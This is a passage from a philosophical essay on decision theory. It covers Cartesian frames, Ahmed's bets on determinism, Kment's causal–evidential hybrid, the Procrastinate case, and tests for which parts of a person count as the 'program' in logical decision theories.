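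The exception is an option that Ruth knows the laws exclude, such as jumping over the house. To suppose that she does this, she has to suppose different laws. But she already knows that her procedure won't output it, so Yudkowsky says she knows it isn't the best thing to do and can stop considering it.

That last step is safe for jumping over houses but less safe in general. Suppose a reliable scientist tells Ruth that physical laws and the state of her brain guarantee that she will leave her umbrella behind. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, she should stop considering the umbrella, even if it is pouring, and her giving up may be why the scientist turns out to be right. She can infer "it isn't best" from "I won't do it" only if she is sure that her procedure picks the best option, and a person seldom has grounds for that.

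### What does causal decision theory take for granted?

Another participant in the discussion asked why Hanson wasn't equally puzzled by causal decision theory (CDT). A player in a prisoner's dilemma could identify with both players and treat all four pairs of choices as her options, instead of only "cooperate" and "defect". With the payoffs used earlier, she would choose the pair in which she defects and the other player cooperates, which gives her 5. No causal decision theorist reasons like this, but the formula for CDT doesn't rule this out, because it starts from a list of acts that somebody has already drawn up.

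The participant was right about the formula, though causal decision theorists can say more about where the list of acts comes from. Ruth can discover by trying that deciding to move her own arm moves it, and that deciding to move Ines's arm does nothing. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) also need a list of acts, but they can't learn from trials like these how much each act affects.

### Tables of what an agent can choose

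*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a mathematical way to describe where the line between a chooser and the rest of the world falls, and how it can move. Scott Garrabrant developed the framework at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the Alignment Newsletter, it followed earlier work stressing that there is no clean line between an agent and its environment.

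A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of everything else, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and a state. We can draw it as a table with the options as rows, the states as columns and the worlds as entries. Garrabrant (2020), in a set of slides also called *Cartesian Frames*, gives an example with four worlds, which we can call *ur* (umbrella and rain), *us* (umbrella and sun), *nr* (no umbrella and rain) and *ns* (no umbrella and sun):

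| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| Leave it | *nr* | *ns* |

In this framework, an agent can ensure something if it is true in every world of at least one row, and can prevent it if it is false in every world of at least one row. She controls it if she can do both. Ruth can ensure that she has an umbrella by choosing the top row and prevent it by choosing the bottom row, so she controls whether she has one. She doesn't control whether it rains, because each row contains one world with rain and one without.

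The same four worlds also fit into a table with four rows and one column:

| | The only state |
|---|---|
| Option 1 | *ur* |
| Option 2 | *us* |
| Option 3 | *nr* |
| Option 4 | *ns* |

This agent picks the world outright. Apart from the empty set and the set of all four worlds, there are 14 sets of worlds, and she controls whether the actual world belongs to each of them. If we turn the table on its side, we get a single row:

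| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only option | *ur* | *us* | *nr* | *ns* |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls the agent with one row a powerless bystander. Her only option is compatible with every world, so she controls nothing.

If we take the agent who picks the world and move the choice of weather to the environment, we get Ruth's two-by-two table. If we move the choice about the umbrella as well, we get the bystander. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalising, and compare it to going from a whole team to a single player, whose environment then includes her teammates. Swapping the rows and columns of the two-by-two table makes the weather the agent, with rain and sun as its options and Ruth as part of its environment.

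The framework also covers an agent who sees the weather before choosing. Her table has four rows: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain ("match the rain"), and take it only in sun ("match the sun"). We can describe these rows in two ways, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* does not rank one above the other. One description, which seems natural, treats "take it" and "leave it" as her basic options and the last two rows as policies built from them. The other starts with "match the rain" and "match the sun", and treats "always take it" as a policy that matches the rain when it rains and the sun when it is sunny. Similarly, we can put Ruth's threshold or her forecast on either side of the line between program and data.

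The mathematics allows us to give Ruth the table with four rows and one column. That table is wrong for her because she can't make it rain, which we know from experience of people and weather. The framework starts from an agent's free choice among her options. It doesn't specify who has which options or what the agent will or ought to do, and it doesn't yet include probabilities. It lets us state Hanson's question precisely, as the question of which table describes a person, but it doesn't answer it.

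The definition also requires a possible world for every cell of the table, but some cells may have none. Suppose one column stands for the exact state of the universe yesterday together with deterministic laws. These allow Ruth only one of her two options, so no possible world fits the other cell in that column. We ordinarily avoid this problem by labelling the columns "rain" and "sun", which leaves out the exact state and the laws. But someone who believes in determinism knows that these still determine what Ruth does.

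### When physics leaves only one option

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Thou Art Physics* that a person is part of physics, so her choices can be her own even if physics determines them. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that the laws and yesterday's state already guarantee what Ruth will do today. People who conclude that physics makes the decision instead of Ruth are, he thinks, picturing "me" and "physics" as separate causes competing to determine the future. In his view, asking whether Ruth or her particles chose makes no more sense than asking whether a hand picked up a cup or the fingers, thumb and palm did. He adds that control requires lawful order, because nobody could carry out a plan if nothing followed reliably from anything else.

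This explains how Ruth can control her arm even though she consists of particles that obey physical laws. She doesn't control the laws themselves, just as a poet who changes a line of an English poem doesn't change the English language.

Even so, Ruth can learn something about physics from her choice. Yudkowsky's aside covered cases in which she knows which option the laws exclude, and cases in which she has no idea whether they exclude any. It did not cover a convinced determinist, who knows that the laws and the past exclude all her options but one, but not which one remains. If she supposes that she raises her arm, she can infer that the past was one that leads to her raising it. This hardly ever matters, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which it does.

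#### Betting on the past

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version of Ahmed's first bet with exact payoffs. Ruth is certain of determinism. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either way she is betting on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that she keeps it down:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
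| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Ruth can't affect yesterday or the laws, so a follower of CDT gives the claim the same probability *p* whichever option she considers. Raising her arm is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, and keeping it down is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10. Raising it is therefore worth $9 more for every value of *p*.

But Ruth knows that two of the four cells can't occur. If she raises her arm, the claim is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, the claim is true and she wins $1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends keeping it down. Ahmed and Kment agree, and Kment compares raising her arm to betting that she isn't making that very bet.

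Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that much depends on the wording here. If the claim is that the past *causes* Ruth to keep her arm down, she can make the claim false by raising her arm, so under CDT too she should keep her arm down. CDT also gives this result if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her arm, because the money then depends on her arm and not on the past.

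The word "actually" may refer to whichever world turns out to be real or to this world in particular, and overlooking this ambiguity creates a puzzle for CDT. Suppose Ruth can bet for or against the claim that everything is just as it actually is. The claim looks trivially true, so she bets on it. But if she had bet against it, her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so she would have won. CDT therefore seems to recommend betting against a triviality. To avoid the ambiguity, Kment stipulates that the laws in his bet are those of the world that is in fact real, whatever Ruth does.

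Schwarz thinks the fairest version spells out the claim as a long list of possible states of the world 10,000 years ago. He has no strong intuition about it, but he leans towards saying that Ruth should raise her arm. The list amounts to a prediction that she will keep her arm down, and she can no longer influence that prediction, just as in Newcomb's problem. If he is right, the bet on the past won't change the mind of anyone who is already content to take both boxes.

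#### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other bet is harder for causal decision theorists to accept. Ruth is confident that a deterministic principle L is a law of nature, and she can assert L or deny it. She wants only to say something true, so surely she should assert it.

To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, causal decision theorists usually keep the past as it was and allow a tiny violation of the laws just before the act. If L and the past guarantee that Ruth does one thing, then L would have been false if she had done the other. Roughly, this gives three cases:

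| | If she asserts L | If she denies L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true, and the past leads to her asserting it | Right | Right, because L would be false |
| L is true, and the past leads to her denying it | Wrong, because L would be false | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying L is never worse than asserting it, and it is better if L is false. CDT therefore recommends that Ruth deny a principle she firmly believes. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that this is a mistake and regards the bet on the laws as the real challenge to CDT.

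Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. He argues that if Ruth had acted differently, the world would have been slightly different all the way back. A causal decision theorist who accepts this asserts L and also keeps her arm down in the bet on the past. Schwarz objects that the past wouldn't be better *because* she kept her arm down, so it is unclear why the better past should count in favour of doing so. Kment shows that the problem returns if the claim is reworded to concern what the laws imply when combined with the state the world was actually in yesterday. On Dorr's account, she can't influence whether that claim is true, so CDT again tells her to raise her arm.

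James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, thinks that someone whose act the laws already guarantee has no real choice, so she should assess her options on the assumption that the laws leave both open. Kment replies with a bet on determinism. Betting for determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone who is almost certain of determinism should still bet against it, because she may consider only the case where determinism is false and that bet pays $1.

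#### Kment's proposal

Kment thinks causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causes matter. They ask which option would cause the best results. Suppose Ruth could improve the world by pressing a button before eight, but Mary is certain to press another button shortly afterwards with the same result. Ruth's pressing would cause the improvement, but she has no reason to press because the world will improve anyway. According to Kment, causes matter because they determine which facts a person has to accept. A person should hold fixed everything her decision doesn't affect, including the laws of nature, and considering what would happen if those facts were different is wishful thinking.

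His rule is to assess each option on the assumption that it is *possible* given those facts. Ruth's raising her arm is possible only if the past doesn't guarantee that she keeps it down, and in that case she loses $1. Keeping it down is possible only if the past does guarantee it, and in that case she wins $1, so she keeps it down.

The result is a mixture of CDT and EDT:

value of an option = *w* × (its value by EDT, if facts beyond her influence settle whether she takes it) + (1 − *w*) × (its value by CDT, if they don't)

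Here *w* is the probability that such facts settle the matter, given that the option is possible. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, someone certain of determinism follows EDT. As before, she values one box at $990,000 and two at $11,000, so she takes one. Someone certain that nothing settles her choice in advance follows CDT. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she values one box at $500,000 and two at $501,000, so she takes both.

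Most people are unsure whether determinism is true. Suppose Ruth gives it a probability of 1/2, thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, and thinks the predictor is just as reliable whether or not determinism is true. For each option *w* is then 1/3, because the option is impossible in half of the deterministic cases. One box is worth about $663,000 to her and two about $338,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, one box is the better choice as long as the probability of determinism is above about 0.2%. Kment's theory would therefore imply that nearly everyone should take one box, which is surprising for a theory that starts from the role of causes.

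The theory's advice also changes suddenly. If Ruth is certain that the past makes one of her choices 99.99% likely without guaranteeing it, the theory recommends taking both boxes. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees her choice, the value of taking one box jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment answers that the jump follows from two reasonable assumptions: that the values depend on how likely the box is to be full, and that she should assess each option on the assumption that it is possible. Someone who finds the jump incredible may take it as a reason to doubt the second assumption. MacAskill criticized FDT for the same kind of jump.

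Under Kment's rule, Ruth should assert L in most versions of the bet on the laws. But he describes a version with three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message. One message, which has a 60% chance of being true, is that L is true and the past guarantees she will deny L. Another, with a 10% chance, is that L is true and the past guarantees she will assert L. The third, with a 30% chance, is that L is false and the laws leave both options open. So L is 70% likely to be true.

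To assess asserting L, Ruth sets aside the 60%, because asserting would then be impossible. L is true in 10 of the remaining 40 points, so asserting gives her a 1/4 chance of being right. To assess denying L, she sets aside the 10%. L is false in 30 of the remaining 90 points, so denying gives her a 1/3 chance. Kment concludes that she should deny L and finds this plausible on reflection. But this is awkward, because much of the case against CDT was that Ruth should obviously assert what she believes.

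#### The bets for a logical decision theorist

The logical decision theories suggest another way to handle the bets. In the terms of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the laws and yesterday's state belong to the world-program P, and Ruth's deliberation is the subroutine S. She can hold P's other instructions and its starting data fixed, and suppose only that S returns something different. What yesterday's state leads to depends on how P runs, and so partly on S. If she supposes that S returns "keep it down", she supposes that the same state leads to a lowered arm, so she would presumably keep her arm down and win her dollar. She would also assert L, since she supposes throughout that L is true.

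Ruth never imagines that a particle was somewhere else yesterday or that the laws are different. The drawback, as elsewhere in these theories, is that one of her two suppositions is mathematically impossible. Schwarz once proposed using impossible worlds to get the right answer about the laws, but he now leans towards saying there is no fact about what Ruth should do in either bet. On his current view, supposing that she acts differently may be undefined when the bet is about the facts that determine what she does.

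## Which parts of a human body and mind would count as the program?

In the bets on the past and the laws, Ruth's deliberation was a subroutine, and there was no need to say which parts of her carried it out. But her nerves, muscles, habits, memories and moods all affect what she does. If she wants to choose as though she were settling her procedure's output, she needs some idea of which of these belong to the procedure. Commenters on Hanson's post proposed several tests for this. Cognitive scientists and moral philosophers had already made similar distinctions for other purposes.

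### Crash-test dummies and written plans

One participant suggested starting from the clear cases and working inwards. If a crash-test dummy in a person's place would do what she does, her behaviour comes from the data, not her program. For example, if somebody pushes Ruth off a cliff, she falls just as a dummy would, so it would be a mistake to attribute her fall to a suicidal program. At the other extreme, if she writes down a plan and then uses her own muscles to carry it out, her behaviour comes from her program.

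In *What's in your mind?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn makes a point like the first one. He writes that if psychologists only had to predict behaviour, much of their work would already be done, because we can predict what people do when they fall off buildings.

The participant meant the two tests as outer limits and asked whether anyone could narrow the gap between them. The gap is very wide. It includes sneezing, blushing and reaching for a biscuit, because a dummy does none of these things and hardly anyone writes down a plan before doing them.

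A more lifelike dummy wouldn't help. An ordinary dummy has a person's weight and shape but no nerves. If an engineer gave it a working spinal cord, its leg would kick when a doctor tapped it below the knee, and Ruth's own kick would count as data. If it also had a complete working brain, it would do everything Ruth does, and she would have no program left. So we can use the test only if we already know what to leave out of the dummy.

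### What a person controls and holds constant

Another participant defined the program as everything we can fully control and hold constant across all the situations in a problem, and the data as everything else. In ordinary game theory, a player is supposed to memorise a complete strategy before the game and follow it perfectly, so the strategy is the program and whatever she observes during play is data.

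On this definition, what counts as program depends on the problem. Someone working out how a company should act in a market can treat everything that determines the company's decisions as program and the state of the market as data. If the company's managers are fighting one another, each of them has to treat only herself as program. If one of them is worried about procrastinating, or about somebody tampering with her mind, she has to treat part of her own mind as data. The participant concluded that whether something is program depends on how we reason about it and isn't a property of the thing itself.

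This fits the way game theorists work, but something can meet one half of the definition and not the other. Ruth's umbrella threshold is constant, staying at 0.3 every morning while the forecast changes. But she doesn't control it, because she never chose how much to mind getting wet. People also turn to a logical decision theory partly to find out how much their choices affect, so a test that starts from what they fully control assumes some of the answer. The participant added that anything we can model completely as a black box, from its inputs and outputs alone, counts as program, but that is too broad because it would include a kettle.

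### The conscious mind, or everything

A third suggestion was that the conscious mind is the program, while memories and sensory input are data. The participant who made it was mainly interested in what would preserve a person's self if that person were copied, but this division between program and data is close to Dai's.

The line between program and data is also less clear than it seems. When Ruth multiplies 10 by 0.6 in her head, she is conscious of the answer but probably not of any steps. Her dislike of rain may come from a few times she got soaked, which would make it a memory, yet it affects every conscious comparison she makes about umbrellas.

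A fourth participant claimed, half joking, to be all program. On this view, what other people call data is only programming in a weaker language. The light entering someone's eyes is a program with unpredictable effects, which might make her flinch or change how she thinks about the world. This view is partly right, because a remark from a friend can change the way Ruth makes decisions for years, while a weather forecast won't. But if every sight becomes part of her program, she runs a new program each time she looks up, which is Hanson's second extreme case. The same participant admitted that in practice they had no stable boundary between program and data, and moved it to suit the purpose.

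### Pylyshyn's fixed architecture

A computer model of thinking with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any set of observations, so cognitive scientists need to specify which parts are fixed. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, separates the mind's fixed capacities, which he calls its functional architecture, from the methods and information a person uses on a given occasion. A process can belong to the architecture only if it is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that the person's goals, beliefs, inferences and unspoken knowledge can't influence it.

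He gives the reason in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book. The architecture is supposed to help explain how a change in someone's beliefs changes her behaviour. If the architecture itself changed in ways that made sense given her beliefs, that change would also need a psychological explanation, and the theorist would have to look for something more basic. Physical and biochemical conditions may still alter the architecture. So Ruth's reactions could still be part of the architecture if a drug slows them, but if they speed up because she has learned there is a prize for quick answers, that is evidence that they aren't.

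The test can show that a process is not basic, but it can't show that one is. For example, people can rotate a shape in their imagination, and some psychologists took this rotation to be a basic mental operation. In *What has language to do with perception?*, Pylyshyn objects that the speed of the rotation depends on the figure and the task, so the mind must do it in smaller steps. Even if nobody had found this effect, the steps might still have been there. He says that finding smaller steps is largely a matter of being clever. He also proposes a second test, which uses evidence such as reaction times, and warns that the two tests may not pick out the same level.

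Even seeing is hard to classify as program or data. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argues that visual perception is impenetrable, meaning that what people think does not affect it. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, reply that there are genuine cases in which what people think affects what they perceive.

It also isn't obvious how to translate Pylyshyn's line into program and data. If the program is whatever stays fixed, then the architecture is the program, and Ruth's beliefs, aims and methods are all data. But then nearly every healthy adult would run the same program, as in the interpreter version of the umbrella rule, and Ruth could infer nothing about what Ines will do from the fact that they share it. A programmer would more likely call the architecture the machine and the methods that run on it the program.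 This seems to fit decision theory better, because the methods are the part Ruth could change for a reason.

Habits are hard to place on either side. In *What has language to do with perception?*, Pylyshyn places "compiled skills" between the architecture and the methods that can change freely. These skills change gradually with learning, and the rest of the mind has no access to their inner steps. If Ruth's habit of eating when she is tired is like this, she can't stop it just by reasoning about it, but she might train herself out of it over several months.

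### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a case in which the part of a person that is hard to classify as program or data is her own future behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made a later version well known.

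A graduate student would like comments on a paper before giving it as a job talk. Professor Procrastinate can agree to review it or decline:

| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Agrees and never writes it | No job offer |

He is able to write the review. But if he agrees to do it, he will freely fail to.

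Actualists say Procrastinate ought to decline, because they judge agreeing by what he would do afterwards. Possibilists say he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he could take. The two sides can agree about his abilities. In one sense he can agree and then write, since he can do each thing when its time comes. In a narrower sense, a person can do something later only if she would do it given that she wants to now, and Procrastinate can't write in this sense if his good intentions never last. The two sides disagree about which kind of ability makes something an option. An actualist treats his later failure as data, like bad weather, while a possibilist treats it as part of the program.

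The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate does as the possibilist says and agrees, the student gets no job, and a friend who knew Procrastinate would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. They also deny that good advice has to be true. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, adults shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

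Critics of actualism object that it lets Procrastinate's own bad habits excuse him from helping. It also seems to give him duties he can't jointly fulfil, since he ought to decline, but he also ought to agree and write, which would be better still. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that if he did agree and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write if he agreed, so his reason for declining would be gone. The reply is ingenious but not much help to someone deciding whether to say yes.

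Christopher Woodard's version of the case concerns only self-interest, so it is closer to ordinary decision theory. Smith is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a ticket and board the plane, and worst to buy one and stay at home, but if she bought one, she would stay at home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that what matters is what Smith can control, and she can control whether she boards the plane. Like the participant who defined the program by what we can fully control, he relies on the word "control", which the two sides would apply differently.

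The logical decision theories suggest that Procrastinate's answer should depend on why he would fail. On Dai's division, the man at his desk next week is running the same program as the man who answers the student today, with newer memories as input. Suppose next week's man weighs up the review by the same procedure and decides "not tonight". That decision is part of the policy he is choosing today, so he can't treat it as a fixed fact when he chooses. But if he fails because he picks up the newspaper every evening out of habit, before he has thought about anything, the failure lies outside his deliberation and he should plan around it by declining. The possibilist is therefore right about the first kind of procrastinator and the actualist about the second, though a procrastinator may find it hard to tell which kind he is.

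### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, puts much less of the person inside the boundary. He imagines a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast creek that is mid-thigh deep. She is able to cross it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can.

If "cross the creek" is on her list of options, her calculation leaves out the chance of being swept away. Suppose crossing safely is worth 10 to her, turning back 6 and being swept away −100, and she is 90% confident that she would get across. She calculates the expected utility of crossing by assuming that she crosses, so it is 10, and crossing beats turning back. If the option is instead *deciding* to cross, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and she should turn back.

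Hedden thinks a theory of options has to meet three requirements: a person must be able to do whatever is an option for her, she must believe that she can, and two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. The third requirement means that Jane's options can't depend on whether she would in fact get across the creek. If she could cross, but a double in exactly the same state of mind would be swept away by a similar creek, it would be odd to tell Jane to cross and her double to go home, because neither could work out which advice was meant for her. He concludes that a person's options are only the decisions she can make at that moment.

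Hedden leaves open which decisions a person can make, but mentions Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would fail. On that view, if Procrastinate knows he wouldn't write, he can't decide to agree and write. He can decide to decline, or to agree without deciding whether to write, and he ought to decline. Hedden denies that this makes the theory too lenient, because we can still criticise Procrastinate for his weakness of will, or for believing without good evidence that he is weak-willed, even though he made the right decision given what he believed.

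Schwarz complains that Hedden names Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis but refutes a definition that neither of them held. But he agrees with Hedden on the substance. He writes that "turning on the light by pressing the button" shouldn't count as an option for someone who isn't certain that the button is a light switch.

A more serious objection uses an idea of Harry Frankfurt's. Suppose a demon is watching Jane's brain and will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn back. She can't make that decision, although nothing in her mind prevents it. Hedden answers that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in this position. *Options must be external* (2020) replies that a demon is always possible, so Hedden's requirements together imply that nobody ever has any options. It recommends giving up the requirement that options depend only on a person's state of mind. If that is right,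 even a boundary that includes only the act of deciding depends on something outside the person's head.

### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare on particular cases. In the first, Ruth falls off a cliff. In the second, a doctor taps her below the knee and her leg kicks. In the third, she resolves at nine in the evening to keep to her diet, but at midnight she eats the cake in the fridge. In the fourth, she writes out a plan on Friday night for Saturday's errands and follows it. The table shows whether each event comes from her program, except in the last three rows, which show whether she can settle it by deciding.

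| Test | Fall | Knee jerk | Cake at midnight | Written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy and written plan | No | Left open | Left open | Yes |
| Full control, held constant | No | No | Only if she can rely on herself | Yes, if she is sure to follow it |
| Conscious mind | No | No | Yes, if she eats it knowingly | Yes |
| Everything is program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pylyshyn, with methods as program | No | No | Yes | Yes |
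| Most actualists | No | No | Not at nine o'clock | Yes, if Friday's intention would last |
| Possibilists | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Options as decisions | No | No | Not at nine o'clock, but at midnight she can decide to eat it | Only the decision to follow it |

Apart from the claim that everything is program, the tests give the same result for the fall. Their results for the knee jerk are nearly the same. An ordinary dummy wouldn't kick, so the dummy test doesn't count the kick as data, but nobody would want to call it a choice. Pylyshyn's test explains why, since Ruth's leg kicks whether or not she expects or wants it to.

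Under every test, something in the example of the written plan counts as the program, but what counts depends on the test. If the program is what Ruth holds constant, it is the plan, but if the program is her conscious mind, the plan is data because it is a piece of paper she reads. The notes that Turing's human calculator leaves for herself raise the same difficulty.

The tests disagree most about the cake. Ruth would leave it alone if she learned that it contained something she was allergic to, so Pylyshyn's test groups eating it with her other choices and not with the kick. This seems right at midnight, when she is standing at the fridge and whether she eats depends on what she decides. But at nine o'clock she may know from experience that her resolve won't last three hours and that she will eat the cake if she keeps it. She would then be wise to treat this as a fact and give the cake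 to a neighbour. So the same act can be an output for Ruth at midnight and data for her at nine. There is no point asking whether her craving is program or data until we know who is deciding and when. The control test and Hedden's theory allow for this, while the dummy test and the conscious-mind test don't mention time.

### When the body doesn't obey

A participant in the 2009 discussion noted that in Newcomb's problem, a person can assume she will do whatever she decides. Outside such puzzles, something may interfere between the output and the act. The logical theories can allow for this because they distinguish the output from the act, so how reliably Ruth's body carries out the output is one more fact about the world.

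Suppose her hand does the opposite of what she decides one time in ten. One predictor has a perfect model of her deliberation but knows nothing about her hand. If she decides on one box, box B is full and she gets $1,000,000, or $1,001,000 when her hand slips, for an average of $1,000,100. If she decides on both boxes, box B is empty and she averages $900. A second predictor foresees everything, including the slips. Deciding on one box then gets her an average of 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, and deciding on both gets her an average of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900.

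Ruth should settle on one box with either predictor, unless she faces the second and her hand goes wrong more than half the time. In that case she should settle on both boxes in order to end up taking one. She needs to know whether the predictor has modelled her hand, but she doesn't need to decide whether the hand is part of her program.

Errors can also change which output is best. The same participant said that, in realistic cases, Yudkowsky's own advice is to choose an output that can withstand interference from one's "corrupted hardware". For example, suppose one slice of cake is worth 10 to Ruth, no cake 8 and the whole cake 0. If she could trust herself, she would decide on one slice. But if she decides on one slice, she has a 70% chance of stopping there, and if she decides on none, she has a 95% chance of eating none. Whenever she fails, she finishes the cake. Deciding on one slice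 is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and deciding on none is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so she should decide on none.

This reasoning holds only if the extra slices really are interference. If Ruth pauses after the first slice, considers a second and decides to take it, her hardware has carried out her decision. The 30% is then a record of her own choices, and she is like the procrastinator who considers the review and decides "not tonight". If she eats the second slice before she has thought about it, she is right to treat the 30% as data.

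### When the procedure is only approximate

Some mistakes happen within the reasoning rather than after it. *Constraining Functional Architecture* describes BUGGY, a computer model whose designers studied the errors children make in arithmetic, mainly in subtraction. The researchers could account for these seemingly random errors systematically with a large number of very detailed rules. A girl might, for instance, always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger. She would write 26 instead of 14 for 52 − 38, and she would make the same kind of mistake tomorrow. It would be misleading to say that she runs the correct program and something interferes, because her faulty rule predicts her answers better than the correct rule does. A classmate with the same fault is also a better guide to her answers than one who subtracts correctly.

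So a systematic error seems to belong in the program and a random slip outside it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's open question about people who can only approximate his formula. One participant in the discussion was puzzled that Yudkowsky found approximation harder than interference, because approximating the ideal procedure looked to them like just one way of being unsure which procedure one is running.

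With an exact copy, it doesn't matter whether Ruth supposes something about the formula's true answer or about the result of her own rough method. The copy takes the same shortcuts as Ruth, so its choice matches the result of her rough method, and both of them are trying to find the true answer. A different predictor might believe that Ruth reasons perfectly, and fill the boxes by working out the exact formula. If she then supposes something about the formula's answer, the prediction changes with it, and she should take one box. If she supposes something only about her rough method, the prediction stays the same, because the predictor never considered her shortcuts, and she should take both. The two suppositions would give the same advice only if supposing a different result from her rough method also made a different answer from the formula more likely, though with these prizes even a very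 small increase would be enough.

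## What could make one division better than another?

The tests for finding the program in a human being gave different answers about the cake in the fridge, and nobody in the 2009 discussion had a rule for choosing between the tests. Some participants thought no rule was necessary, because a person can bring a division to the theory just as she brings her prior probabilities. One of them argued that she already divides at least part of herself into program and data, and that this is enough to start using a logical decision theory. On this view, she can then use the theory to divide the rest of herself or to replace her original division. Another participant saw no problem if a different division might lead to different choices, since someone who started with a different division would have been a different agent.

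As one critic complained, calling something a prior can be an excuse to stop investigating. Priors also differ from divisions because evidence corrects them. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads, another thinks there is a 50% chance, and both think the coin is fair if it doesn't. After ten heads in a row, their probabilities are about 91% and 99.9%, so they nearly agree. Evidence can also correct Ruth if she is wrong about how often Ines will make the same choice as her, but no observation could show her that her umbrella threshold is data.

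Using the theory to revise a division doesn't lead people to the same division either. Suppose Ruth is about to play the usual prisoner's dilemma against Ines and first considers changing her division. If she starts with a broad division, under which she and Ines run the same program, she assumes that Ines will choose the same division as she does. She expects that if she keeps the broad division, both will cooperate and she will get 3. If she switches to a narrow one, she expects that both will defect and she will get 1, so she keeps the broad one. If she starts with a narrow division, she treats Ines's choice as fixed, so defecting looks better than cooperating, and she keeps the narrow division.

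A defender could answer that a division is more like a utility, since nobody corrects Ruth's dislike of rain by experiment. But that dislike implies nothing about Ines, whereas the broad division leads Ruth to expect that Ines will do as Ruth does, and this expectation may be wrong.

Another participant thought that Hanson's two extreme divisions express different views about who one is, and that such differences *should* change a person's decisions. Hanson replied that a theory of how people behave may well depend on what they identify with, but that a theory of how they ought to behave needs a normative theory of identity if identity plays a central part in it. For example, a psychologist can explain a mother's choices by noting that she treats her children's successes as her own. But anyone who tells her that she ought to choose as if her choice settled what her children do needs to give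 her a reason. The reason might come from facts about her and her children, or from what the advice is supposed to achieve.

### The shortest description

Computer scientists have a method for separating what is regular in an object from what is accidental. They measure the information in a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in binary digits or bits, of the shortest program that prints it. In Vitányi's *Meaningful Information*, the example is a string that repeats "01" thirteen times. We can describe it with a small machine for "the repeating pattern is 01" and the number 13. The machine captures the regularity. The 13 reflects only when somebody happened to stop recording, so it counts as data. In general, and ignoring a small constant:

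K(*x*) = the smallest value, over all machines *T*, of K(*T*) + K(*x* | *T*)

Here K(*T*) is the length of the description of the machine, and K(*x* | *T*) is the length of what we must add to the machine to get *x*. Several machines may reach the minimum, and the length of the shortest of them is the "sophistication" of *x*, a term that Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s. According to a definition quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe and is nearly all data.

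This gives sensible results for Ruth. Suppose a diary records the forecast and her choice on 1,000 mornings. Someone who already has the forecasts could list her choices in 1,000 bits, one for each morning. But if she followed her rule on all but ten mornings, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten mornings out of 1,000, so the list of exceptions takes about 78 bits. Even if the rule takes another 100, the total is under 200. The rule is then the program and the exceptions are data, which fits the idea that a random slip belongs outside the program. Hanson's first extreme does badly by this measure, because the laws of physics and the position of every particle in Ruth's body would make an extremely long description of the diary.

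However, this result depends on our choice to describe the diary. If we wanted to describe the movement of every particle in Ruth's body for a minute, the laws of physics and her starting state might well be the shortest description, and physics would then be her program. Vitányi makes the related point that when engineers let a compressed recording drop the frequencies nobody can hear, they have decided which aspects of the sound matter. Similarly, somebody has to decide that Ruth's choices are what matter before this method can find her program.

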